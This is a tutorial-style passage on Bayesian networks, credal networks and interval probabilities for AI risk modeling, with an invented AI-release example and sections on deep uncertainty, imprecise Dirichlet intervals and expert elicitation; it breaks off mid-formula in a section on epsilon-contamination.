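# Credal networks and interval probabilities in AI risk models

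## What are Bayesian networks and deep uncertainty?

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, in which arrows connect uncertain events, and a small table of probabilities for each event. The arrows usually run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized these networks, and people have since used them for medical diagnosis, fault detection, insurance and intelligence analysis. AI risk analysts now use them too. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) name two advantages in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Readers can inspect the causal structure of a risk argument, and analysts can revise the result when a capability test or a real incident brings new data. However, experts find it hard to supply good probabilities for the tables, according to the same paper.

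A credal network is a Bayesian network whose probability tables may hold intervals instead of single numbers, so it produces a lower and an upper bound on a probability. Whether these bounds describe AI risk better than a single number depends on how an ordinary Bayesian network calculates its result and on what kind of ignorance its input probabilities reflect.

### Probabilities on a graph

The basic ingredient is conditional probability: the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. The notation P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, and the definition is

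P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If it rains on 30 days out of 100, and the bus is late on 24 of those 30, then the probability of a late bus given rain is 24/30, or 0.8. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). Repeating this step gives the probability of any combination of events as a product in which each factor is conditional on all the events before it.

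In principle this is enough to handle any number of events, but the tables quickly become too large to fill in. Four yes-or-no events have 16 possible combinations, so an analyst would have to supply 15 numbers (the sixteenth follows because all 16 add up to 1). Thirty events have more than a billion combinations. A Bayesian network avoids this problem by leaving out every condition that the analyst believes makes no difference.

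Take an invented case, in which a company is about to release an AI model. Four things are uncertain:

- C: the model has a dangerous capability, say the ability to run serious cyberattacks.
- S: the safeguard that should block misuse fails.
- E: an evaluation before release flags the capability.
- H: serious harm follows within a year.

An arrow runs from C to E because the evaluation tests for the capability. Arrows also run from C and S to H because harm in this example requires both a dangerous model and a broken safeguard. A node's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The arrows may never form a loop, so the diagram is a directed acyclic graph. Each node has a probability table with one row for every combination of its parents' values.

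| Node | State of its parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| C | (no parents) | 0.4 |
| S | (no parents) | 0.25 |
| E | C holds | 0.75 |
| E | C does not hold | 0.125 |
| H | C and S both hold | 0.175 |
| H | any of the three other combinations | 0 |

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. There are eight, counting all four rows for H, while a full table would need 15.

The graph and the tables together fix the probability of every combination, because the long product shrinks to one factor per node, and each factor is conditional on that node's parents alone:

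P(C, S, E, H) = P(C) × P(S) × P(E | C) × P(H | C, S).

This is the factorisation of the joint distribution, and it has the same form for a network of any size. For example, the probability that the capability is present, the safeguard holds, the evaluation flags the capability and no harm follows is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.225.

To get the probability of harm, one adds up all the combinations in which H occurs. Only those with both C and S contribute anything, and E drops out, since the evaluation either flags the capability or it does not and those two probabilities sum to 1. What remains is

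P(H) = 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.175 = 0.0175, or 1.75%.

The same tables also allow reasoning against the direction of the arrows. The evaluation flags the capability in 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.375 of all cases. The capability is both present and flagged in 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 of all cases. A flag therefore raises the probability of C from 0.4 to 0.3/0.375 = 0.8 and doubles the probability of harm to 3.5%. Without a flag, the probability of C falls to 0.16 and that of harm to 0.7%.

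Missing arrows also express assumptions. The network has no arrow between C and S, so it treats the safeguard as equally likely to fail whether the model is dangerous or harmless. This is doubtful because a more capable model might well be better at getting around its own safeguards. An analyst could address this by drawing an arrow from C to S, which would require two failure probabilities, one for a dangerous model and one for a harmless one. Replacing 0.25 with an interval allows for uncertainty about that number but leaves the graph unchanged.

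### Chance and lack of knowledge

The figure of 0.25 for S could rest on strong evidence or very little, and the calculation yields 1.75% either way. Testers may have watched the safeguard under thousands of realistic attacks and seen it fail in a quarter of them. Or nobody may have tested it under anything like realistic conditions, and 0.25 may be an expert's guess, given only because a number was required.

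Engineers call chance variation aleatory and lack of knowledge epistemic. Lecture slides from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, illustrate the distinction with a safety relief valve. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is aleatory, while uncertainty about its true failure rate is epistemic. More data would improve engineers' estimate of the rate but would not let them predict on which occasion the next valve will stick.

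The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together in one quantity. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, an engineering paper, uses the example of wind load on a building. The wind varies by chance, and engineers are also uncertain about the probabilities because they estimate them from a limited record. The border between the two kinds can also depend on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if the modeller foresees none, so the classification can change when somebody invents a new test.

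In the invented network, the 0.175 for harm mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Even with a dangerous model and a failed safeguard, it is partly luck whether an attacker turns up within the year, and nobody has good grounds for choosing 0.175 over 0.05 or 0.3. The 0.4 for C reflects only ignorance, because a finished model either has the capability or lacks it.

Real AI systems seem to be mostly like C in this respect. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, because there is little historical data and outside researchers often cannot inspect a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Another reason they give is that developers fit billions of these numbers to data and then study the result, rather than assembling a model from parts whose function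 they understand, as aeroplane builders do. Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to last as long as developers build AI this way.

That makes it epistemic, but hard to reduce by measurement. TU Delft's textbook page *Uncertainty Classification* uses the width of a river as its example. Someone who is unsure of the width can spend more time and money measuring it, until it is more sensible to accept the remaining uncertainty and describe it with a distribution. Some AI parameters can be measured too. An evaluation team can estimate the 0.75 in the table by running its evaluation on models that it knows have the capability. But there is little to measure when estimating the probability of serious harm in the year after a release unlike any before it.

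### Deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know this, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar instances. The first release of a new kind of AI system seems to be a clear case of uncertainty in this sense.

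Knight conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at stake. In that case, he wrote, a person puts an opinion in the form of so many successes in so many trials and then feels toward it as toward any other probability. He went on to hedge this concession, and his later admirers quote it less often, but it gives strong support to defenders of point estimates. If people must act, and will act as if they held some number, these defenders may ask what is gained by refusing to write the number down.

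Policy analysts have since given the harder cases a name and a more exact definition. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the research organisation RAND, call uncertainty "deep" when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

1. the model that relates the main driving forces to one another,
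2. the probability distributions for the model's key variables and parameters,
3. the value of the possible outcomes.

Their complaint about standard decision analysis is mainly about the second item above. The standard method gives each possible future a likelihood and averages over them, which works when there is a solid basis for the likelihoods. They argue that there is no such basis for the far future, and that asking experts does not help much because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. They also argue that where evidence allows many different probabilities, each party to a dispute will choose the ones that favour the policy it already wants. An AI company and its critics could easily do this with the 0.25 for the safeguard. An interval does not prevent this, since a party can also choose endpoints that suit it, but two parties who would never agree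 on a number might still agree on a range.

*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) separates three aspects of any uncertainty in a model: where in the model it sits, where it falls on a scale from complete determinism to total ignorance, and whether it comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. A model is therefore rarely deeply uncertain in every part. Lempert and his co-authors acknowledge this in discussing climate policy, where scientists might well agree on a probability distribution for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but are unlikely to agree on the probability that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper.

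Ten years later, the encyclopedia article *Deep Uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) gave a more detailed scale, with five levels between certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, people admit some uncertainty but do not measure it. At level 2, they can describe it with probabilities. At level 3, they can rank the possibilities by likelihood but not assign probabilities. At level 4, they can list the possibilities but not rank them, and at level 5, they know only that they do not know.

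Jackson and colleagues report that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of their key parameters, which covers the first two items in the RAND definition of deep uncertainty. Intervals in a probability table can represent only the second kind of uncertainty. If a modeller draws the wrong graph or omits the route by which harm actually occurs, the bounds will be as wrong as a point estimate would have been, though they will look more careful.

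### A point, a distribution or an interval

If the graph is right and the analyst is unsure only of the probability that the safeguard fails, they would usually report it in one of three ways.

The analyst can give the single value 0.25, and the probability of harm is 1.75%.

Or the analyst can give a distribution over the value, a curve between 0 and 1 that is high where the true failure rate seems most likely to lie and low elsewhere. This treats the failure rate as one more uncertain quantity at level 2. If the curve has an average of 0.25, the average probability of harm is again 1.75%, since P(H) in this network is 0.07 times the failure rate. But the reader can now also see the spread around that average and how much of that spread lies above, say, 2.5%.

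The analyst can instead give an interval, such as 0.1 to 0.4, without ranking the values inside it. The uncertainty within that interval is level 4. The probability of harm then lies between 0.07 × 0.1 and 0.07 × 0.4, or 0.7% and 2.8%, and the calculation gives no basis for treating the middle of that range as more likely than its edges.

An interval in a credal network doesn't require a probability distribution over the uncertain quantity, whereas a percentile range is calculated from one. The two are easy to confuse because they look the same on paper. The NRC slides, for example, list the 5th and 95th percentiles as "bounds" on an uncertain quantity.

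Few people defend using a single number when data are poor. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* holds that when data are incomplete or imprecise, a failure probability can at best be described by sets or Bayesian distributions, and that a single figure hides the ignorance. This leaves open whether to use a distribution or an interval. In favour of the interval, Lempert and colleagues mention the mathematics of imprecise probabilities, which lets analysts follow the rules of probability without claiming to know the values more accurately than they do. An analyst who cannot say whether 0.15 is more believable than 0.35 should not draw a distribution that ranks them. But the analyst must still explain why the interval's lower bound is 0.1 rather than 0.05, which may be no easier.

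Even in this small example, the interval can be too wide to settle a decision. With only one of the numbers loosened, the upper bound on the probability of harm is already four times the lower bound. Suppose a rule forbids any release with more than a 2% chance of serious harm. Under the point estimate of 1.75%, the rule permits the release, but that result relies on a number nobody can justify. The interval from 0.7% to 2.8% leaves the decision open because it includes values on both sides of the limit. The question is when the interval is the better result to report, even though it is less convenient.

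## What is a credal network?

The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for the safeguard is a simple credal set, which is a set of probability distributions all compatible with what the analyst knows. In a credal network, each row of each table holds a credal set. Rows that the analyst is sure about can keep a single number, so a Bayesian network is the special case in which every credal set has exactly one member.

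### Credal sets

*Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Antonucci, de Campos and Corani, 2010) uses the example of the football World Cup final between Holland and Spain, where the Dutch could win, draw or lose in regular time. Someone who thinks a win is twice as probable as a draw, and a draw three times as probable as a loss, has a single distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Someone more cautious may claim only that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw at least as probable as a loss. Infinitely many distributions satisfy this, and together they form a credal set.

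To picture the set, draw a triangle whose corners stand for a certain win, a certain draw and a certain loss. Each point in the triangle is one distribution, and points closer to a corner give that result a higher probability. The two ordering conditions cut away most of the triangle and leave a smaller one, with a sixth of the area and these corners:

| Corner of the smaller triangle | Win | Draw | Loss |
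|---|---|---|---|
| A win is certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win and draw are equally probable, loss is impossible | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three are equally probable | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An analyst can therefore describe the same set either by stating its constraints, here P(win) ≥ P(draw) ≥ P(loss), or by listing its corners, also called extreme points. The corners are the members that are not mixtures of other members, and every other distribution in the set is a weighted average of them. For example, the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is the average of the three corners with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

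Most authors require a credal set to be closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Requiring convexity does not affect the bounds. In *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, da Rocha and Cozman (2013) point out that a set, its corners alone, and its convex hull (the set with all mixtures added) yield the same smallest and largest probabilities.

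The list of a set's corners and the list of its constraints can differ greatly in length. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) gives a family of examples in which every value of a variable except one has an upper limit on its probability. With three values, two limits produce a set with four corners, and with ten values, nine limits produce 512. The paper also gives an example with a short list of corners and a very long list of constraints.

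None of this matters for a yes-or-no variable, because one interval describes the whole credal set, as *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) notes. The triangle becomes a line from "certainly no" to "certainly yes", and a closed convex part of a line is an interval.

When a variable has three possible values, one interval for each value may not capture all of a forecaster's judgments. In the football example, a win has a probability between 1/3 and 1, a draw between 0 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. The distribution 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 fits all three intervals, yet it makes a loss more probable than a draw, which the cautious forecaster ruled out. An AI risk analyst who grades harm as none, moderate or severe could lose information in the same way by reporting one range per grade.

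### Lower and upper probability

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For a credal set K and an event A,

lower P(A) = min { P(A) : P in K },  upper P(A) = max { P(A) : P in K }.

Each can be worked out from the other, because a distribution that makes A as probable as possible also makes "not A" as improbable as possible:

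upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not A).

If the safeguard fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, it holds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The two lower probabilities, 0.1 and 0.6, add up to 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the width of the interval, the probability that the analyst has not assigned to either outcome. An analyst who knows nothing about the safeguard would enter the interval from 0 to 1, which is called vacuous because it rules nothing out.

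When two events exclude each other, the lower probability that one of them happens can also be higher than the sum of their lower probabilities. In the football example, a win has a lower probability of 1/3 and a draw has 0, but "win or draw" has 2/3, since a loss can have at most 1/3. Adding the first two figures gives 1/3, which is a correct lower bound but much looser than necessary.

### The running example with intervals

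The four variables from the invented AI release are all yes-or-no, so each row of their tables needs just one interval. Suppose the analyst replaces the point estimates as follows.

| Node | State of its parents | Point estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (dangerous capability) | (no parents) | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| S (safeguard fails) | (no parents) | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| E (evaluation flags it) | C holds | 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
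| E | C does not hold | 0.125 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| H (serious harm) | C and S both hold | 0.175 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| H | any other combination | 0 | exactly 0 |

The point estimates are the midpoints of the intervals. With these tables, the probability of harm lies between 0.1% and 7.2%, compared with 1.75% from the point estimates.

The last row still uses precise probabilities, with zero probability of serious harm unless the model is dangerous and the safeguard fails. If the analyst is not that sure, the zeros need intervals too. Analysts can easily forget to widen rows that look like definitions.

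### Separate rows and linked rows

The table above is separately specified, meaning that each row has its own interval and any value from one row can be combined with any value from another. Mauá and Cozman describe this as the most common way to build a credal network. It is also the easiest, because an expert can answer one question at a time.

Sometimes the analyst also knows how the rows of a table are related. Suppose the evaluation team set either a low or a high threshold for raising a flag, and the analyst doesn't know which. With the low threshold, the evaluation flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. With the high threshold, it flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The higher rate in one row for E therefore always comes with the higher rate in the other. The separate intervals also allow 90% to be paired with 5%, which would be a better evaluation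 than either threshold provides, and 60% with 20%, which would be a worse one.

With P(C) held at 0.4, the probability of a flag runs from 0.27 to 0.48 whether or not the rows are linked. But the probability that a flagged model is dangerous runs from 0.75 to 0.89 with linked rows, and from 0.67 to 0.92 with separate ones. The wider range contains the narrower one, so it is valid here, but it is wider than necessary because the analyst left out the known link between the rows.

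The analyst can keep the link by listing whole tables for E instead of individual rows, in this case one table per threshold. This is called extensive specification. In da Rocha and Cozman's example with one yes-or-no parent and one yes-or-no child, combining the rows freely gives a set with eight corners, while listing linked combinations could leave just two. They still recommend separate specification, partly because people struggle to express beliefs about a whole table at once. Separate specification also adds no constraint that the analyst has not stated.

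Inequalities are another way to link rows. Mauá and Cozman mention qualitative networks, where the analyst gives only comparisons between probabilities. One such comparison, applied to harm, would be

P(H | C and S) + P(H | neither) ≥ P(H | C only) + P(H | S only).

Roughly, the two causes have a greater effect together than apart. The running example satisfies this condition automatically because three of the four terms are zero.

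Links can also connect different nodes. If the analyst is unsure about both P(S) and P(H | C and S) because nobody knows how skilled the attackers are, a high value for one should go with a high value for the other. This link would not narrow the bounds on harm, since the upper bound already combines the two high values and the lower bound the two low ones. A link that paired a high value for one with a low value for the other would narrow the bounds.

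### The strong extension

To get a set of joint distributions from the tables, the analyst must also decide what a missing arrow means when probabilities are sets. In a Bayesian network, the missing arrow between C and S means that the two are independent, so P(C and S) = P(C) × P(S). The most common approach for credal networks applies this rule separately to each choice of values from the sets.

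Pick one distribution from the credal set in every row. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network on the same graph, whose joint distribution is the usual product. Now do this for every possible choice, and add all mixtures of the results. The outcome is the strong extension. For variables X₁ to Xₙ, with πᵢ standing for the values of the parents of Xᵢ, it is

K = convex hull of { p : p(x₁, …, xₙ) = q₁(x₁ | π₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ | πₙ) },

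where each distribution qᵢ(· | πᵢ) comes from the credal set for its row. In the running example the product is q(C) × q(S) × q(E | C) × q(H | C, S), exactly as before, except that five of the numbers can now vary.

Mauá and Cozman prove that combinations of the local sets' corners are enough to determine the strong extension, and that each combination is one of its corners. The running example has five intervals with two ends each, so its strong extension has 2⁵ = 32 corners. Each corner is a Bayesian network that a reader could write out and check by hand.

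Two events that are independent in each of two networks can be correlated in a mixture of them. Suppose C and S are independent in both networks, with P(C) = 0.2 and P(S) = 0.1 in one, and P(C) = 0.6 and P(S) = 0.4 in the other. In an equal mixture, P(C) is 0.4 and P(S) is 0.25, but P(C and S) is 0.13, where independence would require 0.10. So the strong extension contains distributions in which C and S are correlated, even though the graph has no arrow between them. This doesn't affect the bounds, because the extreme values occur at the corners, where independence holds. Two variables are called strongly independent if they are independent in the ordinary sense at every corner of the joint set.

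### Epistemic irrelevance

The other main interpretation of a missing arrow is epistemic irrelevance, which is a weaker condition. One variable is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning the first variable's value leaves the second's credal set unchanged. The probability itself may change, as long as the set of possible probabilities stays the same. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (De Bock, 2017) describes this as a relaxed form of independence that permits mild correlation.

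Mauá and colleagues give a small example based on one by the statistician Peter Walley. Two causes each occur with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and an effect occurs when exactly one of them is present. If the causes are independent and have probabilities a and b, the probability of the effect is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). This probability is 0.50 when a and b are both 0.5 and 0.48 when they are both 0.6. The strong extension gives the range from 0.48 to 0.50.

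Under epistemic irrelevance, the range is 4/9 to 6/11, or about 0.44 to 0.55, which is five times as wide.

| Joint distribution of the causes | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Independent, each 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Causes tend to occur together | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 |
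| Causes tend to occur apart | 2/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 6/11 |

In the third distribution, the first cause has a probability of 0.6 if the second is present and 0.5 if it is absent. The causes are correlated, but both probabilities lie within the original interval. Someone who knew only that interval and then learned that the second cause was present would have no reason to change it. Epistemic irrelevance therefore allows this distribution, although the strong extension excludes it.

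The strong extension always lies inside the set that epistemic irrelevance allows, so its bounds are never wider. If every probability is precise, strong independence and epistemic irrelevance both reduce to ordinary independence, as *Credal nets under epistemic irrelevance* (2012) explains. They can also give the same bounds when the probabilities are imprecise. In the running example, the probability that C and S both hold lies between 0.2 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4 under either notion, so the bounds on harm are the same.

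Unlike independence, epistemic irrelevance can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrate this with three urns of ten balls. The first has 5 red balls, 2 white and 3 of unknown colour. The second and third each have 3 red, 3 white and 4 unknown, and the colours of the unknown balls may differ between the two urns. Someone draws a ball from the first urn, then draws from the second urn if it was red and from the third if it was white. An observer who learns the first colour knows which urn comes next, but the probability of drawing red from it is between 0.3 and 0.7 either way. However, learning that the second ball was red widens the range of probabilities that the first was red, from 0.5 to 0.8 before to 0.3 to about 0.9 after.

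An AI risk analyst might want the weaker notion in a situation like that of the urns. A capable model might defeat the safeguard more easily, but developers might also guard it more carefully. Suppose the analyst cannot tell which effect is larger, but is confident that the failure rate lies between 0.1 and 0.4 whether or not the model is capable. Then C is epistemically irrelevant to S, although the two need not be independent. The analyst can also express this assumption in a strong extension by drawing the arrow from C to S and entering the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 in both rows.

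### Two readings of the set

A credal set can be interpreted to mean that one of its distributions is correct, but nobody knows which. De Bock introduces the local sets this way, as candidates for an ideal but unknown distribution. Under this sensitivity analysis interpretation, the analyst tries every candidate and reports how much the answer changes. The strong extension fits this interpretation because the correct model would be a Bayesian network on the given graph.

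The alternative is that the beliefs themselves are indeterminate, so there is no correct distribution to look for. Walley interpreted such beliefs in terms of bets. A ticket might pay one dollar if harm occurs, given a dangerous model and a failed safeguard. The interval from 0.05 to 0.3 means that the analyst would buy the ticket for up to 5 cents and sell it for 30 cents or more, but is not committed to doing either at prices in between. Epistemic irrelevance fits this reading well because its definition does not refer to any ideal precise model.

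The philosopher Isaac Levi has distinguished imprecise from indeterminate probabilities since the 1970s. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he calls a probability "imprecise" if the person is committed to one number but can't identify it, and "indeterminate" if the person regards several distributions as permissible. (Most of the field now uses "imprecise" for both.) A person can hold indeterminate probabilities without being confused. Levi argued in 1985 that on some evidence "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

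Levi's example of three options shows that the two readings can lead to different behaviour. The first option is a bet that wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. The second is a bet that wins $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. The third is to refuse both bets and get nothing. Suppose a person is offered each bet separately and prefers refusing both times. If they have a single probability for the hypothesis, it must be below 0.45 for them to prefer refusing the first bet and above 0.55 for them to prefer refusing the second. Someone who has one probability but cannot identify it should therefore never have both preferences, whereas someone whose probability is indeterminate can refuse each bet in turn without contradiction.

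People who supply a range often don't say how to interpret it. Mauá and Cozman begin with a US intelligence estimate which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". When asked for a number, its authors gave odds from 20/80 to 80/20, or probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. This interval records disagreement if each author had a definite figure in mind, and indeterminacy if they were collectively unwilling to be more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one probability function, but the comparison is meant to describe a single person's beliefs.

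Neither reading suits every row of the running example. Testers can measure how often the evaluation flags dangerous models, so it makes sense to think of a true value somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. But a fully informed observer would give C a probability of 0 or 1, and both lie outside its interval of 0.2 to 0.6. The "correct" value for C could at best be the one that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence, and Levi would deny that there must be exactly one such value. The indeterminate reading therefore seems more natural for C, and perhaps for H. The choice of reading doesn't affect the bounds on harm, because both notions of independence give the same numbers.

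### From 1990 to the present

The first Bayesian networks with sets of probabilities seem to have appeared in 1990 in work by María Teresa Lamata and Serafín Moral. Mauá and Cozman trace the idea to the difficulty of getting so many exact probabilities from experts, and to a wider debate in artificial intelligence about how to represent uncertainty. In the early 1990s researchers adapted Bayesian network algorithms to sets of probabilities, and at first took the strong extension for granted. By the mid-1990s, largely under Walley's influence, they had accepted that several notions of independence make sense for credal sets.

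Fabio Cozman then developed versions based on epistemic irrelevance, which he first called "Quasi-Bayesian networks". Marco Zaffalon coined the present name. *Credal networks* (Cozman, 2000) set out a general theory of convex sets of distributions on directed acyclic graphs. Much of the later research concerns algorithms and the difficulty of the calculations. Mauá and Cozman reviewed this research in 2020, along with a growing number of applications.

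Their review also notes that modellers have had special languages for describing Bayesian networks for decades, but almost nothing comparable for credal networks. Existing software usually expects each local set as a list of linear inequalities or corners. The lack of better tools matters less for a network of yes-or-no variables like the running example, which needs only pairs of numbers, than for one with graded harms or linked rows.

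## Where do the intervals come from?

Somebody has to supply the two ends of each interval. Mauá and Cozman write that analysts often cannot settle on a single value because they lack time, money or data, or because the people they consult disagree. The method for getting an interval depends on the available evidence, which may be a record of tests or only a phrase in a report.

### Counts from tests

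Suppose testers attack the safeguard 200 times and it never fails. The observed failure rate is zero, but entering zero in the table would rule out a failure on the next attempt. Walley proposed a way to turn such counts into intervals in 1996, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*. His imprecise Dirichlet model takes its name from the family of distributions it uses. If an event has happened n times in N trials, the probability that it happens on the next trial lies in the interval

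[ n/(N + s), (n + s)/(N + s) ].

With no failures in 200 tests and s = 2, this gives 0 to 2/202, or about 0.0099.

The number s works like a count of extra, unseen trials. The lower end of the interval assumes that none of them was a failure, and the upper end assumes that all of them were. The formula comes from ordinary Bayesian statistics, where an analyst starts with a guess t for the probability and gives it the weight of s trials. After n failures in N real trials, the estimate is (n + st)/(N + s). Walley's model keeps s fixed but lets t take any value between 0 and 1.

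| Tests | Failures | Interval with s = 1 | Interval with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.167 to 0.5 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.249 to 0.254 | 0.248 to 0.257 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 to 0.0050 | 0 to 0.0099 |

The observed failure rate is 0.25 in both the second and third rows, but the interval is narrower in the row with more tests. The interval for S in the running example, 0.1 to 0.4, is about as wide as five tests would give with s = 2.

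The analyst has to choose s, because the data cannot determine it. As s approaches zero, the interval shrinks to the observed frequency, so one failure in a single test would put the probability of failure at 1. If s is extremely large, the interval stays close to 0 to 1 even after many tests. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests 1 or 2. With s = 1, the interval for the next observation matches limits that classical statistics derives by a different method. Bernard also gives an argument for s = 2 when there are many possible outcomes, but regards the question as unsettled. For the 200 tests without a failure, raising s from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the upper end of the interval.

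Walley's example is a bag of marbles with unknown contents, from which someone draws six marbles, one of them red. The worked version on R-universe, a site for statistical software, puts the probability of red on the next draw between 0.125 and 0.375 with s = 2. The interval is the same whether the colours are classed as "red" and "other" or listed as ten separate colours. Many standard Bayesian methods lack this property. The Bayes-Laplace rule, for example, adds one imaginary observation to every category. After 200 tests without a failure, it gives the safeguard a failure probability of 1/202, or 0.5%. If the analyst splits "failure" into three kinds, the rule gives a combined probability of 3/204, or 1.5%, from the same tests.

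The interval for an event's probability on the next trial can be narrow even when we know almost nothing about whether its true rate is below a very low threshold. Bernard considers 100 trials in which something never happened. With s = 1, the probability that it happens on the next trial lies between 0 and 0.0099. But the probability that its true rate is at most one in a thousand lies anywhere from about 0.1 to 1, because a somewhat higher rate would also usually produce no occurrences in 100 trials. So 100 tests without a failure would be little help to a company that needs to show a very low failure rate.

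The model also assumes that future trials resemble past ones. If the testers are less skilled than real attackers, the interval is too low, and raising s is a poor fix because its effect shrinks as tests accumulate. Coolen and Augustin present an alternative for count data that assumes nothing about the number of possible categories. They say it avoids some of the Dirichlet model's disadvantages, though it applies to fewer problems.

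### One expert's range

Nobody has 200 observations of what follows when a dangerous model is released with a broken safeguard, so the interval for H has to come from judgment. The simplest method is to ask an expert for the lowest and highest values they find plausible. These values then become hard limits in the network. If the right value lies outside them, the bounds on harm can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

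Researchers can check people's ranges by asking about quantities with known answers. A well-calibrated person's 90% ranges should contain the answer about 90% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked business students for ranges that should have missed only 2% of the time. The students' ranges missed roughly 40% of the time, and still about 20% after training. The students were not specialists in the subjects they were asked about, so AI experts may do better within their own field, but Lempert and his co-authors saw the same overconfidence in experts on the far future.

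Overconfidence does more damage when a result depends on several intervals. In the running example, the bounds on harm depend on the intervals for C, S and H. If each has a 90% chance of containing the right value and the misses are independent, all three do with 73% probability. If each has a 60% chance, this falls to 22%. The bounds may still contain the right answer when one interval misses, because a value that is too high in one row can offset a value that is too low in another, but this isn't guaranteed.

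An analyst can make the question clearer by asking for a range that the expert is, for example, 90% sure contains the true value, instead of a "plausible" range. Testing experts on questions with known answers also helps, because the analyst can then widen the ranges of those who miss too often. AI experts could practise on evaluation results, which arrive within weeks. But experts who predict benchmark scores well may not give good ranges for the probability of serious harm, and there is no comparable record for checking those ranges.

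### Several experts

Suppose five experts put the probability that the safeguard fails at 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average is 0.25. Their envelope, the smallest interval that contains every answer, runs from 0.1 to 0.4.

A sixth expert then answers 0.85. The average rises to 0.35, the envelope widens to run from 0.1 to 0.85, and the upper bound on harm rises from 7.2% to 15.3%. If another 94 experts join and all say 0.25, the average falls to about 0.26 but the envelope stays the same. Extra opinions can only widen an envelope or leave it unchanged, so a single extreme expert can set one of its ends permanently.

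Whether this is a fault depends on why the sixth expert disagrees. They may have misread the question, they may want to stop the release, or they may be the only one who has seen an attack that works. In each case, averaging gives their answer the same small weight, while with the envelope their answer alone determines the upper end. The analyst therefore needs to ask for reasons before combining the numbers. Automatically dropping the highest and lowest answers would protect against careless experts, but it would also discard the answer of an expert who had seen a working attack.

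Averaging works well when experts make different mistakes, because overestimates offset underestimates. If they all rely on the same flawed evaluation, averaging doesn't remove the error, and the envelope of their answers may be narrow yet exclude the true value.

When each expert gives a range, the analyst can average the lower ends and the upper ends separately. But if one expert says 0.1 to 0.2 and another says 0.3 to 0.4, the averaged range is 0.2 to 0.3, and neither expert considers any value between those ends plausible. The envelope, 0.1 to 0.4, at least includes both experts' ranges. It also gives some protection against overconfidence, because ranges that are individually too narrow often lie in different places and together cover more values.

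### A trusted estimate that might be wrong

Sometimes the analyst has a single estimate from a respectable source and trusts it, but not completely. The method of ε-contamination mixes the trusted distribution P₀ with an arbitrary one:

K = { (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ : Q is any distribution }.

The number ε, between 0 and 1, is the share of the mixture about which the analyst claims to know nothing. If the trusted estimate gives an event the probability p, the lower and upper probabilities are

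(1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε.

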